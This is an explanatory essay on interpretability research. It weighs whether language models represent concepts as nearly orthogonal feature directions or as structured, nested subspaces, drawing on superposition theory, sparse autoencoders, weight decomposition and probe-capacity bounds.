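# Whether language models represent concepts as orthogonal features or structured subspaces

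## Two pictures of how a network stores concepts

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. To do that well, it has to keep track of many things at once, such as that the text is about cats, the verb is in the past tense, and the meeting is on Tuesday. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what goes on inside such networks, want to know how the model stores this information. They can observe long lists of numbers inside the network. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per entry, so researchers can use geometry to study how the information is stored.

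In the first picture, each concept has its own direction in the model's activation space, unrelated to the directions of other concepts. In the second, related concepts share a small part of the space, and a point's position within that part carries meaning, as it does on a map. The choice between them matters in practice because tools for analysing models, or for changing their behaviour by altering their internals, are usually based on one picture or the other.

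### Activations, directions and angles

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) gives the example of "bank", whose list starts out the same in every text and changes as the layers add information from neighbouring words such as "water" and "mud". The model uses the last list to compute a score for every possible next token. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation, and it typically has thousands of entries.

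An activation is a vector, an arrow from the origin (where every entry is zero) to the point given by the list of numbers. A direction is a line through the origin, and the size of an activation along it is a single number. A subspace contains every combination of a few directions; two directions, for example, give a plane. The individual entries of the list usually don't matter, so researchers look for meaningful directions instead. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that one could apply an invertible linear transformation to all the word embeddings (the lists with which tokens start) and reverse it in the weights that follow. The model would behave identically, even though the entries would look completely different.

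The dot product of two vectors, u·v, is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. The length of u, written ‖u‖, is the square root of u·u, and the cosine of the angle between u and v is u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖). Two vectors point the same way if this cosine is 1 and are orthogonal, or at right angles, if it is 0. Orthogonal vectors of length 1 are called orthonormal. A linear probe, the most common measuring tool in the field, takes the dot product of an activation with a learned vector to produce one number, such as an estimate of how positive a text is.

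A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually orthogonal directions. Elhage and colleagues note that the number of nearly orthogonal directions, for any fixed tolerance, grows exponentially with d. Superposition means using these extra directions to store more features than there are dimensions. The features then interfere with one another, because an active feature also registers faintly along the directions of others. If only a few features are active at a time, this interference stays small enough to ignore or filter out.

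A 100-dimensional space cannot hold 100,000 vectors at angles between 88 and 92 degrees, although Beckmann and Queloz repeat an estimate that it easily can. The average squared cosine over all pairs of N unit vectors in d dimensions is at least (N − d) / (d(N − 1)). That is about 0.01 here, so a typical pair is nearly six degrees away from a right angle. Larger spaces can still hold many nearly orthogonal vectors. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a typical cosine of 1/64, so they are typically within a degree of a right angle.

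The standard tool for separating such crowded directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, called its dictionary. Given an activation h, the SAE computes a much longer list z of non-negative numbers, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds h as z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, where the d's are the dictionary directions. Training lowers the squared error of the rebuilt activation plus a penalty for each non-zero number. Anthropic researchers used this method to find a direction in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that became active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and on pictures of it.

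A direction may correspond to something a person can name, but it need not. A concept is a property or thing with a human name, such as "mammal" or "Tuesday", while a feature is a variable that the model itself represents, whether or not it has a name. The term "feature" is hard to define precisely. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and leaned towards properties that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, a definition they admit is slightly circular.

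### Codes for coloured shapes

The two pictures differ even in networks whose units are either on or off. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, borrows an example from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe in which a few units must represent coloured shapes. Four colours and four shapes, for example, give sixteen combinations.

A local code has one unit for each combination of colour and shape, such as one for red circles and another for red squares. A compositional code has a unit for each colour and a unit for each shape, and a red circle turns on two of them. A dense code gives each combination an arbitrary on-off pattern over four units, which is enough to distinguish sixteen combinations.

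| Code | Units needed | Units on for a red circle | Cosine, red circle and red square | Cosine, red circle and blue square |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Local | 16 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Compositional | 8 | 2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Dense | 4 | depends on the pattern | arbitrary | arbitrary |

In the local code, a red circle is no more similar to a red square than to a blue square. In the compositional code, the angle between the red circle and the red square is smaller because they share a colour. But the compositional code can't distinguish a red circle shown with a blue square from a blue circle shown with a red square, because both turn on the units for red, blue, circle and square. A later unit that takes a weighted sum also can't respond to black circles and white triangles while ignoring black triangles and white circles. The weights for the first two stimuli add up to the same total as the weights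 for the other two, so the first pair can't both be above a threshold while the second pair are both below it. The local code can easily make both distinctions.

The one-hot picture applies the local code to language models. A one-hot vector has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so any two different ones are orthogonal, as Bau (2024) reminds students in *Geometry of Distributed Representations*. Concepts need not line up with single units, because rotating the whole space can spread each concept's direction over every entry while keeping all pairs of distinct concepts equally dissimilar. Superposition relaxes the picture slightly by requiring directions to be only nearly orthogonal.

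The structured picture generalises the compositional code. Related concepts share subspaces, and distance and position within a subspace carry meaning, possibly at several levels of detail, such as animal, mammal and cat.

Superposition and composition both use a network's limited capacity, so more of one leaves less for the other. Olah calculates that m on-off units can represent only m features if every combination of features may occur, but exponentially many items if none ever combine. Language falls between these extremes, since any one passage involves few of the possible concepts. A network can therefore use separate colour and shape features and still represent the colours with fewer units than there are colours.

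### Cat, lion and trout

Let m (for mammal), f (for fish), c₁, c₂ and c₃ be orthonormal vectors, and suppose that a model stores three animals as

cat = 2m + c₁, lion = 2m + c₂, trout = 2f + c₃.

Each vector has squared length 4 + 1 = 5. Cat and lion share only the 2m term, so their dot product is 4 and their cosine is 4/5. Cat and trout share no terms, so their cosine is 0. With one-hot vectors, both cosines would be 0. Cat is also closer to lion, at a distance of √2, than to trout, at √10, whereas one-hot vectors would all be √2 apart.

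The example represents animals at two levels of detail. If we keep only the part of each activation that lies in the plane of m and f, cat and lion coincide while trout stays apart. The c's distinguish one mammal from another. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) proposed the same arrangement for apes, with one group of units holding a pattern common to all apes and a second group distinguishing chimpanzees from gorillas. They added that the shared pattern can be divided again in the same way, since almost every type is an instance of some broader type.

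Hinton and colleagues wanted concepts to overlap so that the network could generalize. Suppose a later layer scores some next word by the dot product w·h, and training on sentences about cats adds a small multiple η of the cat vector to w. The score then rises by 5η for cats, by 4η for lions and not at all for trout. If the word also fits lions, training adds η times the lion vector. The total change is then η(4m + c₁ + c₂), which raises the score by 8η for a mammal that played no part in this training. If the word is wrong for lions, training subtracts the lion vector instead. The mammal component m cancels, leaving η(c₁ − c₂), which raises the score for cats but not for other mammals. With one-hot vectors, training on cats would change the score for cats only. Hinton and colleagues also saw that this spillover is interference when the job is to remember unrelated facts, and that orthogonal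 patterns prevent it altogether.

The example is compatible with orthogonality. The vectors for cat and lion are at a narrow angle, but they are sums of exactly orthogonal parts, each of which behaves like an entry in a one-hot code. Whether the model "stores concepts orthogonally" therefore depends on whether "concepts" means the animals or the parts m, f and the c's. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) defends the view that each feature has one direction, and it explicitly allows a parent feature to be active whenever its child is. An activation made of a mammal part and a cat part fits this theory.

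The two pictures also mix within a level. If we add whale = 2m + c₄, whale has a cosine of 4/5 with cat, the same as lion does. Among mammals, this toy model is still one-hot. A more structured model would put cat closer to lion than to whale, which would require the c's to be related to each other.

The cosine of 0 between cat and trout depends on leaving out everything that all animals have in common. If we add 3a to each vector, where a represents animal and is orthogonal to the rest, the cosines become 13/14 for cat and lion and 9/14 for cat and trout. Subtracting that common part restores the original values. A measured cosine therefore means little unless we know what the researcher subtracted first.

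### Four questions that come apart

"Orthogonal or structured" bundles together at least four questions, and evidence on one of them often settles nothing about the others.

- How many dimensions does a concept take?
- What angles lie between concepts?
- Is the arrangement nested, with coarse categories containing finer ones?
- Which parts of it does the model's computation use?

Weekdays arranged on a circle would take up a plane, which could be orthogonal to everything else in the model without any nesting. Ages along an arc would have small angles between neighbours, also without nesting. So the small angle between cat and lion does not by itself show that the model has a mammal category. Evidence for nesting has to come from how the parts fit together. According to *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), earlier work found one such pattern, in which parent and child concepts tend to span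 orthogonal subspaces, as 2m and c₁ do in the example.

The angle between two concepts also depends on how it is measured. Bau describes work by Park, Choe and Veitch that replaces the ordinary dot product with one corrected for correlations among the model's output vectors. They argue that concepts that can vary independently, such as whether a word is English or French and whether it refers to a man or a woman, are at right angles under the corrected product but may not be under the ordinary one.

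The number of dimensions a concept occupies is just as hard to pin down. In *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) distinguish a subspace from which a concept can be decoded from one that contains all the information about the concept. They looked for the subspace that holds a person's gender in BERT, an older text model, as it processed short biographies. Two methods each found a subspace from which a probe could predict gender as well as it could from the whole activation. Little information about gender remained outside the subspace found by LEACE, a method designed for erasing concepts, but a lot remained outside the one found by ordinary logistic regression. So there may be no single gender subspace, and a claim about the shape of one candidate may be false for another.

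A linear probe for "red" would succeed perfectly on the local code for coloured shapes by adding up the units for red circles, red squares and so on. Olah doubts that this is enough to say the code has a red feature. The probe's success shows that the information is present, but a later layer may never use it.

### What the linear representation hypothesis claims

Much of the argument runs under the heading of the linear representation hypothesis, roughly that features are directions and activations are sums of them. Elhage and colleagues gave the usual formulation, in which each feature has a direction and the activation is the sum of those directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. Three claims hide in it:

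- Features are scalar. On any token a feature has a single number, its intensity, and so it needs only one direction.
- Features can be read linearly. For each feature there is a probe whose dot product with the activation gives, approximately, that number.
- Activations are sums. Writing zᵢ for the intensities and aᵢ for the directions, h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + …, with few of the z's different from zero.

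Multidimensional features contradict the claim that each feature's value is a single number. If a model places the days of the week on a circle, identifying the day takes a position in a plane, not a single number. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) disputes only this claim. It still treats an activation as a sum, but each term is a short list of coordinates placed in its own small subspace, nearly orthogonal to the others. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), which studies vision models, describes an activation as a sum of points, each lying on its own low-dimensional curved shape, or manifold. The paper offers this as a working model and does not assert that activations follow it exactly. Under this model, one must recover both which shapes are present and where the point lies on each.

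Chris Olah, who helped develop the original formulation, has accepted the correction. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), he writes that the formulation conflated the idea that features are one-dimensional with the idea that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense, and that he cares much more about the latter. Linear behavior means that features combine by addition and that a feature grows stronger by scaling. A circle of weekdays can be linear in this sense if moving outward from the origin makes "Tuesday" more intense and moving around the circle changes the day.

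Linear probes can still easily recover the two coordinates of the circle. But a probe for Tuesday gives 1 for Tuesday and about 0.62 for Monday and Wednesday, because seven evenly spaced days are only about 51 degrees apart. Singling out Tuesday therefore requires a threshold.

A defender of scalar features could describe the circle as two ordinary features that happen to occur together, since any point in a plane is the sum of two coordinates. Engels and colleagues respond by defining a feature as irreducible if no rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts that are statistically independent or parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might fail this test because they are independent, and dog breeds because they never occur together. A circle passes, since knowing one coordinate narrows the other to two values and both are usually non-zero. But the test depends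 only on how the feature's values are distributed over text, so a circle could pass even if later layers used the two coordinates separately. Olah suggests looking for continuity instead. If "midnight on Tuesday" falls between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence of a single continuous feature.

The claim that activations are sums of features is also separate from the claim that linear probes can read those features. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) quantifies the difference. When at most k of m features are active at once, a number of dimensions proportional to k·log(m/k) is enough to store them as a sum, provided any recovery method is allowed. But the number has to grow almost as fast as k² if linear probes must recover the features. A model could therefore build its activations as sums and still pack the features too tightly for linear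 probes to separate.

The same analysis removes a common reason for expecting features to be orthogonal. A probe for one feature must be orthogonal to the directions of the other features, but the feature directions themselves can lie close together. For example, the vectors for cat and lion have a cosine of 4/5. If an activation mixes them in any proportions, a probe along c₁ still measures exactly the amount of cat, and a probe along c₂ measures exactly the amount of lion.

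Conversely, being able to read a concept linearly does not establish the sum claim. A linear probe can read "red" perfectly from a local code, even though that code is built from coloured shapes and has no separate red part to add. Both camps write activations as sums, either of scaled directions or of points on curved shapes, but successful probes, however many, do not show that the concepts they detect are the terms of the sum.

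## Whether a model's features must form one dictionary

Most of the field's tools treat activations as sums of the model's features. Users of SAEs usually hope that the dictionary lists the variables the model computes with. A 2023 article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread explicitly stated the assumption that features, written as vectors, form an overcomplete linear basis for the activations, meaning one with more vectors than dimensions. Several researchers have since argued that such a dictionary leaves something out, or that there may be no single dictionary.

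### What a list of features leaves out

In 2024 Jake Mendel, then at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposed a test of how well a dictionary explains an activation space. Suppose that an SAE rebuilds every activation exactly and that each of its features has an accurate description in words. Someone who knows only these descriptions and when each feature is active could build a substitute space by giving the features random, nearly orthogonal directions. If superposition fully explained the original space, the substitute would be just as good, because the placement of features would matter only through interference. Mendel argued that it would be worse. The substitute would scatter the weekdays, which lie on a circle in calendar order in the original space.

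A table of the dot products between all pairs of features determines their whole arrangement up to a rotation. A defender of superposition who adds such a table therefore concedes that the arrangement needs explaining.

Mendel also doubted that the success of SAEs shows that models build their activations from separate features. In a space where the distance between two sentences always equals their difference in meaning, sentences about boats would form one cluster, sentences about blue things would form another, and a sentence about a blue boat would be near both. An SAE might well find "boat" and "blue" directions there, even though the clusters are only a consequence of organising the space by distance.

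It is unclear how much structure of this sort real models contain. Mendel expected a lot. A member of the team that found the weekday circle (Engels et al.) replied that they had examined about 2,000 clusters of SAE features from Mistral 7B, and that only the weekdays and months were clearly interesting. But the team judged two-dimensional plots by eye, so they could easily have missed shapes that need more dimensions.

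Lewis Smith, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, raised a different objection in the same year. Smith accepts the weak hypothesis that networks represent many things as directions, but rejects the strong hypothesis that everything a network computes with is a direction. Finding more directions supports only the weak hypothesis, however many researchers find. Researchers often also assume that each direction has a meaning a person can understand in isolation. If this assumption and the strong hypothesis were both true, a long enough catalogue of features would completely describe the model.

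A larger dictionary can be worse. If a model encodes colour and shape separately, a large dictionary may still contain an entry for each combination of the two, and in the limit one for every training example.

Smith's other argument borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of tacit representation, in which a system acts on knowledge it doesn't store explicitly. The chess program AlphaZero may prefer one move to another because a deep search favoured it. The program has a variable for the choice but may have no variable for the reason. This shows that a system can behave knowledgeably without a matching feature. It is weaker evidence about language models, because AlphaZero runs its search outside its neural network, and Smith would be surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model's weights. The argument also has no bearing on geometry, since a dictionary could be incomplete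 whether its features were one-hot or structured.

### A thousand animals in fifty dimensions

Lucius Bushnaq, who works on methods for decomposing network weights, goes further and argues that the features need not add up to the activation, even if every feature is a single number that a linear probe can read.

Imagine a model with 1,000 animal features, such as elephant, giraffe and parrot, all lying in a 50-dimensional subspace. Fifty attribute directions, such as size, furriness and length of tail, span the same subspace. Let f₁ to f₁₀₀₀ be the animal directions and g₁ to g₅₀ the attribute directions, all of length 1, and assume for simplicity that the g's are orthogonal. The part of the activation in this subspace, h, then has two descriptions:

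h = x₁f₁ + x₂f₂ + … + x₁₀₀₀f₁₀₀₀

h = y₁g₁ + y₂g₂ + … + y₅₀g₅₀

The x's record which animals are present, and nearly all of them are zero. The y's are the attribute values, and most of them are non-zero whenever any animal is present. Each sum already equals h, so if we put all 1,050 features into one dictionary and add up their contributions, we get 2h.

A version with two attributes, size s and furriness r, makes this easier to see. Let

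elephant = 0.8s − 0.6r, bear = 0.8s + 0.6r, rabbit = −0.6s + 0.8r.

When the model processes text about an elephant, the animal description of h is "one elephant" and the attribute description is "0.8 of size and −0.6 of furriness". Both describe the same vector, so adding them gives 1.6s − 1.2r, which is twice h.

Bushnaq supposes that the model uses both descriptions. A circuit, a group of weights that does one job, reads a direction just as a linear probe does. Some circuits read the animal directions to look up facts about particular animals, while others read attribute directions. One might connect furry animals with allergies, and the size direction might also apply to houses and economies.

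Suppose a researcher diagrams the model's computation using the animals as nodes. A circuit that looks up elephant facts has one main connection. But the size circuit computes s·h, which in the small version is 0.8 times the elephant value, plus 0.8 times the bear value, minus 0.6 times the rabbit value. In the full version, the size circuit has 1,000 small connections that matter only collectively. With attributes as nodes, the size circuit becomes simple, and the elephant circuit becomes a weighted sum of fifty attributes. Each circuit takes in a single number, and the many connections come from the researcher's choice of nodes.

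| Nodes in the diagram | Connections to a circuit reading "elephant" | Connections to a circuit reading "size" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Animals | 1 | 1,000 |
| Attributes | 50 | 1 |
| Both, at half strength | 1 + 50 | 1 + 1,000 |

(The counts treat the faint overlaps between different animals as noise.)

The last row shows the obvious repair, which is to give every term half weight so that the combined sum equals h again. Bushnaq objects that the coefficients are then half the values that the circuits read. Halving the dictionary vectors instead of the coefficients answers that part of the objection, but the tangle is harder to remove. A circuit that reads "elephant" now gets half of its input from the elephant node and half from the fifty attribute nodes, so both circuits look tangled.

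An SAE would probably not find this combined dictionary. Its training penalises each non-zero number, and describing an elephant takes one such number with animal features, about fifty with attribute features and about fifty-one with both. The SAE would therefore list the animals and leave out size, even if half the circuits in the next layer use size.

Garg and colleagues separate a claim about sums from a claim about reading. In Bushnaq's example, the list of animals and the list of attributes each approximately satisfy both claims, but together they satisfy only the claim about reading.

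### Whether an elephant is more than its attributes

In the example, a probe must tell 1,000 animals apart in 50 dimensions. Two random unit vectors in 50 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√50 ≈ 0.14 in magnitude, and no arrangement of 1,000 vectors can make the cosines much smaller overall, since their root-mean-square is at least 0.138. A probe for elephant therefore gives 1 for an elephant and typically around ±0.14 for another animal. This is tolerable if few features are active at once, but seven other active features interfering in the same direction would produce a false reading of about 1.

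David Chanin, another interpretability researcher, objected that an animal defined only by its attributes is not a separate concept. If "elephant" is defined as large and hairless, the model can't represent a tiny or furry elephant. A true elephant feature would need its own direction, which stays fixed while the attributes vary. Chanin compared the example to a known failure of SAEs, in which the dictionary has an entry for "red triangle" even though the underlying features are "red" and "triangle". On this view, the attributes are the real features, the animals are common combinations of them, and a dictionary of attributes is the right one.

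Bushnaq replied that the model can represent a tiny elephant by adding the two vectors. Suppose the elephant vector has a size coordinate of 0.14 and "tiny" is −1 along size. The elephant probe then reads 1 − 0.14 = 0.86 and the size probe reads 0.14 − 1 = −0.86, so circuits for elephant facts and circuits for small things both respond. The attributes leak into one another, so a cute rabbit comes out slightly cuter than "cute" alone, which Bushnaq considers natural. Being able to describe the model in terms of attributes doesn't make them the real units, since any network can also be described in terms of its individual neurons, which are not necessarily the best way to understand it. If some circuits read the elephant direction, a description that omits it makes those circuits hard to recognise.

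I find the reply convincing for elephants that happen to be tiny but weaker for distinct animals that resemble each other.

Bushnaq distinguishes a small elephant from a new species, the "exampledon", that looks like one. If the exampledon has the same attributes as the elephant except that the sign of size is reversed, its cosine with the elephant is 49/50 − 1/50 = 0.96, and circuits for elephant facts would respond to it almost as strongly as to an elephant. The estimated cosine of 0.14 holds only for animals with unrelated attributes, and the cosine between a horse and a donkey would be much higher.

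Bushnaq also offered a version with 100 dimensions, in which fifty hold the attributes and fifty hold a random component for each animal. If each half contributes equally to an animal's squared length, the cosine between the elephant and the exampledon falls to about a half. But this version has the label directions Chanin asked for, and a dictionary of labels and attributes sums to the activation without counting anything twice. Bushnaq maintains that some circuits would still look tangled. That is true if the circuits for elephant facts read the whole elephant vector, because half of their input then comes from the attributes. If they read only the label, they no longer look tangled and one dictionary is enough.

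The disagreement is therefore about which directions the circuits read, and a thought experiment can't establish that. Bushnaq's case only has to be possible to show that features can be scalar and readable without jointly summing to the activation, but it doesn't show how often this happens in trained models. Bushnaq guesses that it is very common, since a model contains many circuits and they don't have to share a basis. Interference is a reason to guess the opposite, because a circuit that reads a dedicated label picks up less noise from the attributes.

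### Looking for features in the weights

The activations alone may not contain the answer either. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, another piece from Apollo Research, distinguishes features of the activations, which describe their statistical structure, from features of the model, which its computations use. In one of its examples, an SAE learns combinations of colour and shape because each object then needs one active entry instead of two, even if later layers read colour and shape separately. In another, ten neurons together approximate the square of a number. The next layer reads only the direction that carries the square, but nothing in the activations distinguishes that direction from the other nine.

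The weights do contain this information. A layer multiplies the activation h by a weight matrix W, and one can write any such matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The piece uvᵀ multiplies u by the number v·h, so it reads the direction v and writes the direction u. The pieces must sum to the weights, but the activation h doesn't have to be a sum of the v's. One piece can therefore read "elephant" and another "size" without double counting, which is why Bushnaq proposed weight decomposition as a way to find both.

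A matrix can be split in infinitely many ways, so the method needs further conditions. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) requires that the components sum to the model's weights, that they be as simple as possible, and that as few as possible be needed to reproduce the model's behaviour on any given input. A critic pointed out that when a layer applies a linear map to more sparse features than it has dimensions, the method returns the whole map.

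To see why, suppose a layer copies the 50-dimensional subspace unchanged and the 1,000 animal directions are spread evenly over it. Rebuilding the copying map from one piece per animal requires scaling each piece down by a factor of 1,000/50 = 20. On an elephant input, the elephant piece supplies only a twentieth of the output and the other 999 supply the rest, so none of them can safely be left out. The critic allowed an exception for matrices with enough room on one side to give every feature its own direction, such as a layer with a separate neuron for each animal. Weight decomposition can therefore find the animals only where the model treats them separately. This is arguably the right result for Bushnaq's purpose, since a layer that only copies the subspace doesn't use the animals as separate features.

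In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) applied the approach to a whole language model for the first time, as part of a project at the interpretability company Goodfire that also included Bushnaq. The model is small, with four layers and 67 million parameters. They split its 24 weight matrices, not counting those that convert tokens to vectors and back, into pieces that each read from one direction and write to one direction. The method allowed up to 38,912 pieces but used only about 10,000, with an average of 205 needed per token.

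Their main addition was a stricter test of which pieces are unnecessary on a given input. Those pieces must be removable in any combination, including the combinations that an adversarial search finds most damaging. This makes the method less likely to split one mechanism into many narrow copies, because switching the supposedly unnecessary copies back on would make the output too large, much as adding both of Bushnaq's sums does. When the researchers varied the available capacity from half to four times the original, the number of pieces in use stayed about the same. The activation-based methods they compared it with kept producing more features as their dictionaries grew.

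The result most relevant to Bushnaq's example is about brackets. After an opening angle bracket and the text "u, v", the model gives a closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547. In the second layer's attention mechanism, which moves information between tokens, eight pieces of a single matrix matter at the opening bracket. Two respond to delimiters in general, including commas. One responds to many kinds of opening brackets, and three are more specific to angle brackets. So different pieces of the same matrix respond to one activation at different levels of generality.

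The researchers also removed the pieces that write the next layer's attention output. The probability of the closing angle bracket fell to 0.02, while the probability of an ordinary closing parenthesis rose from 0.079 to 0.279. The model still predicted that some bracket would close but no longer identified which kind. This is causal evidence that coarse and fine information can be separated, at least for brackets.

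The model could still have a common dictionary. An activation that is the sum of a delimiter part, an opening-bracket part and an angle-bracket part would be consistent with all these readings, just as the vector for cat earlier contained a mammal part and a part of its own. For Bushnaq's case to apply here, the specific directions would have to lie within the span of the general ones, as the elephant lies within the span of the attributes. The descriptions of what each piece responds to don't establish whether they do.

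The decomposition is also far from exact. When Braun and colleagues kept only the pieces marked as important, the model predicted text about as well as it had after using 8 to 12 per cent of its training compute. In the sentence "The princess lost her crown", six pieces were enough to raise the probability of "her" from 0.586 to 0.895. Some seemed to carry femaleness forward from "princess", and others seemed to respond to the verb. But restoring other pieces, chosen adversarially, cut the probability to below 0.0005. A larger set of 150 pieces kept the probability at 0.443 under this kind of test, but nobody has fully interpreted that set.

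Features that are active most of the time pose a further difficulty. According to a reply in a discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the paper's method can find pieces in near-constant use, such as a pair that directs attention to the previous token, but would struggle to separate several circuits in one layer if every token used all of them. In Bushnaq's example, attributes are closer to this hard case than animals are, because most attributes have non-zero values whenever any animal appears.

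## What mathematical models predict for independent and correlated concepts

Bushnaq's thought experiment assumes that a thousand animals share fifty dimensions. Other researchers have tried to derive the arrangement of features from assumptions about how often concepts occur in the data and which ones occur together. They work out what geometry a network would learn, either by proof or by training a small network. The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Rare, unrelated concepts end up in arrangements that keep interference low, while concepts that occur together in regular patterns can end up in circles, curves or nested groups.

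### A toy model of independent concepts

In 2022 Elhage and colleagues built a network small enough to inspect completely. Its input is a list x of n feature values. Each value is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1, independently of the rest. The network compresses the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

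Column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction for feature i, b is a list of adjustable offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the average of Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

Without the ReLU, the loss behaves like the sum of two terms:

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The first term falls as the network stores more features, and the second rises when stored features are not orthogonal. In this case, storing more than m features never lowers the sum of the two terms, so the network stores the m most important features orthogonally and drops the others.

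The ReLU changes this. Suppose two features share a single dimension, with W = [1, −1], so that they point in opposite directions, and b = 0. If only the first feature is active, with value 1, then h = 1 and the outputs are ReLU(1) = 1 and ReLU(−1) = 0, which is correct. The second feature works the same way, with h = −1. The network fails only when both features are active, because they cancel.

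Suppose the features are equally important and each is active with probability p. Storing both features this way gives an expected squared error of p²/3. If the network stores one feature exactly and always guesses the average for the other, the error is p/3 − p²/4. Storing both is better whenever p is below 4/7, and for rare features its error is about p times the error of storing only one. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, uses the same case to show how much depends on the decoder. As the features become rarer, a decoder with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, while every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

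With 400 features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that the features formed regular shapes. They measured how much of a dimension each feature had to itself by

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²,

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1. A feature with its own dimension scores 1, and a feature in an opposite pair scores 1/2. The scores clustered at these and a few other fractions, including 3/4 for tetrahedra, 2/3 for triangles and 2/5 for pentagons. Different shapes often occupied orthogonal subspaces, so that a feature interfered only with the few others in its own shape. The problem resembles the Thomson problem, which asks how electrons on a sphere arrange themselves when they repel each other.

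Even this model does not put all pairs of features near a right angle, though it is the usual source for the idea of nearly orthogonal features. Neighbouring corners of a pentagon have a cosine of 0.31, and the other pairs have a cosine of −0.81. The large negative value does little harm because the ReLU removes negative interference when only one feature is active. The angles have no meaning, however, because the features are statistically identical and any of them could take any corner of any pentagon. In that respect, the model supports the one-hot picture.

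Elhage and colleagues thought there was a good chance that the shapes were partly specific to their set-up, and wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

### How many directions fit, and how many a probe can read

Random directions in a large space interfere little, even without training. If two vectors each have d entries chosen at random from +1/√d and −1/√d, both have length 1, so their cosine equals their dot product. That dot product is a sum of d terms, each +1/d or −1/d. Each term has mean zero and variance 1/d², so the sum has variance d × 1/d² = 1/d. A typical cosine therefore has a magnitude of about 1/√d, which for 4,096 dimensions is the 1/64 given earlier.

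Much larger cosines are extremely rare. Garg and colleagues use an inequality showing that a cosine exceeds μ in magnitude with probability at most 2·exp(−dμ²/2). For d = 4,096 and μ = 0.1, this bound is about 2.5 in a billion. A set of 27,000 random directions has about 360 million pairs, so on average fewer than one pair has a cosine above 0.1 in magnitude, and some set of that size must have no such pair. Capacity grows exponentially with dimension, so the same calculation gives about 780 million directions for d = 8,192.

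But storing features is only useful if later layers can read them, and small overlaps add up when many features are active. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *The Ball and the Box* that with k active features in random directions in d dimensions, a probe typically picks up interference of about √(k/d). For 100 active features in 4,096 dimensions, that is about 0.16. In the worst case, all the overlaps shift the reading in the same direction, and the total interference can reach k times the largest cosine.

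Garg and colleagues' bounds cover this worst case, in which a linear probe for each of m features must be accurate to within ε for every combination of up to k active features. Keeping all cosines below ε/k is enough, and random directions achieve this with a number of dimensions proportional to k²·log(m)/ε². No choice of directions and probes can do much better, because the near-quadratic lower bound mentioned earlier is (k²/log k)·log(m/k), up to a constant factor. For a million features with 100 active at once, and ignoring constant factors, the earlier formula for recovery by any method, k·log(m/k), gives about 900 dimensions, while the lower and upper bounds for linear probes give 20,000 and 140,000. Without the constants, the individual figures are meaningless as widths for a real model, but the gap between them illustrates how many more dimensions a linear readout can require.

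The proof of the lower limit shows that if the space is too small, some probe exceeds the permitted error. In such a space, any sufficiently large group of features contains a pair in which one feature's probe responds to the other by more than ε/k. There are therefore many such pairs, and some probe responds this strongly to at least 2k other features. At least k of those responses have the same sign. If k features with same-sign responses are the only active ones, their responses add up to more than the permitted error.

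Adding an offset and a ReLU to each probe does not remove this lower limit, at least for features that are either on or off. The limit applies only if every combination of features must be read correctly. It is therefore consistent with the toy model, where the ReLU was decisive but the network makes an error whenever two opposite features coincide.

A weaker requirement can be met with far fewer dimensions. Li and colleagues studied random combinations of active features and asked when simple threshold units could correctly report, for every pair of features, whether both were active. With high probability, all the reports are correct once the number of dimensions exceeds a small multiple of k·log(m), provided that k is far smaller than m. Much of the quadratic requirement therefore comes from guaranteeing correct reports for every combination, and nobody knows whether language models need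 that guarantee.

Feature directions can lie close together and still be readable, as in the earlier example of cat and lion. Garg and colleagues show that this can hold for every pair of features at once. Their construction starts with nearly orthogonal vectors cᵢ and two more vectors, a* and b*, that are nearly orthogonal to them and to each other. Feature i gets the direction cᵢ + 3a*, and its probe is cᵢ + 3b*. Any two feature directions then have a cosine of about 0.9, yet each probe still responds almost only to its own feature, because a* and b* are nearly orthogonal. The directions have to be nearly orthogonal only if the feature vectors and the probes all have lengths close to 1. Training usually penalises large weights, which is some reason to expect nearly orthogonal directions, but the condition on lengths is an extra assumption.

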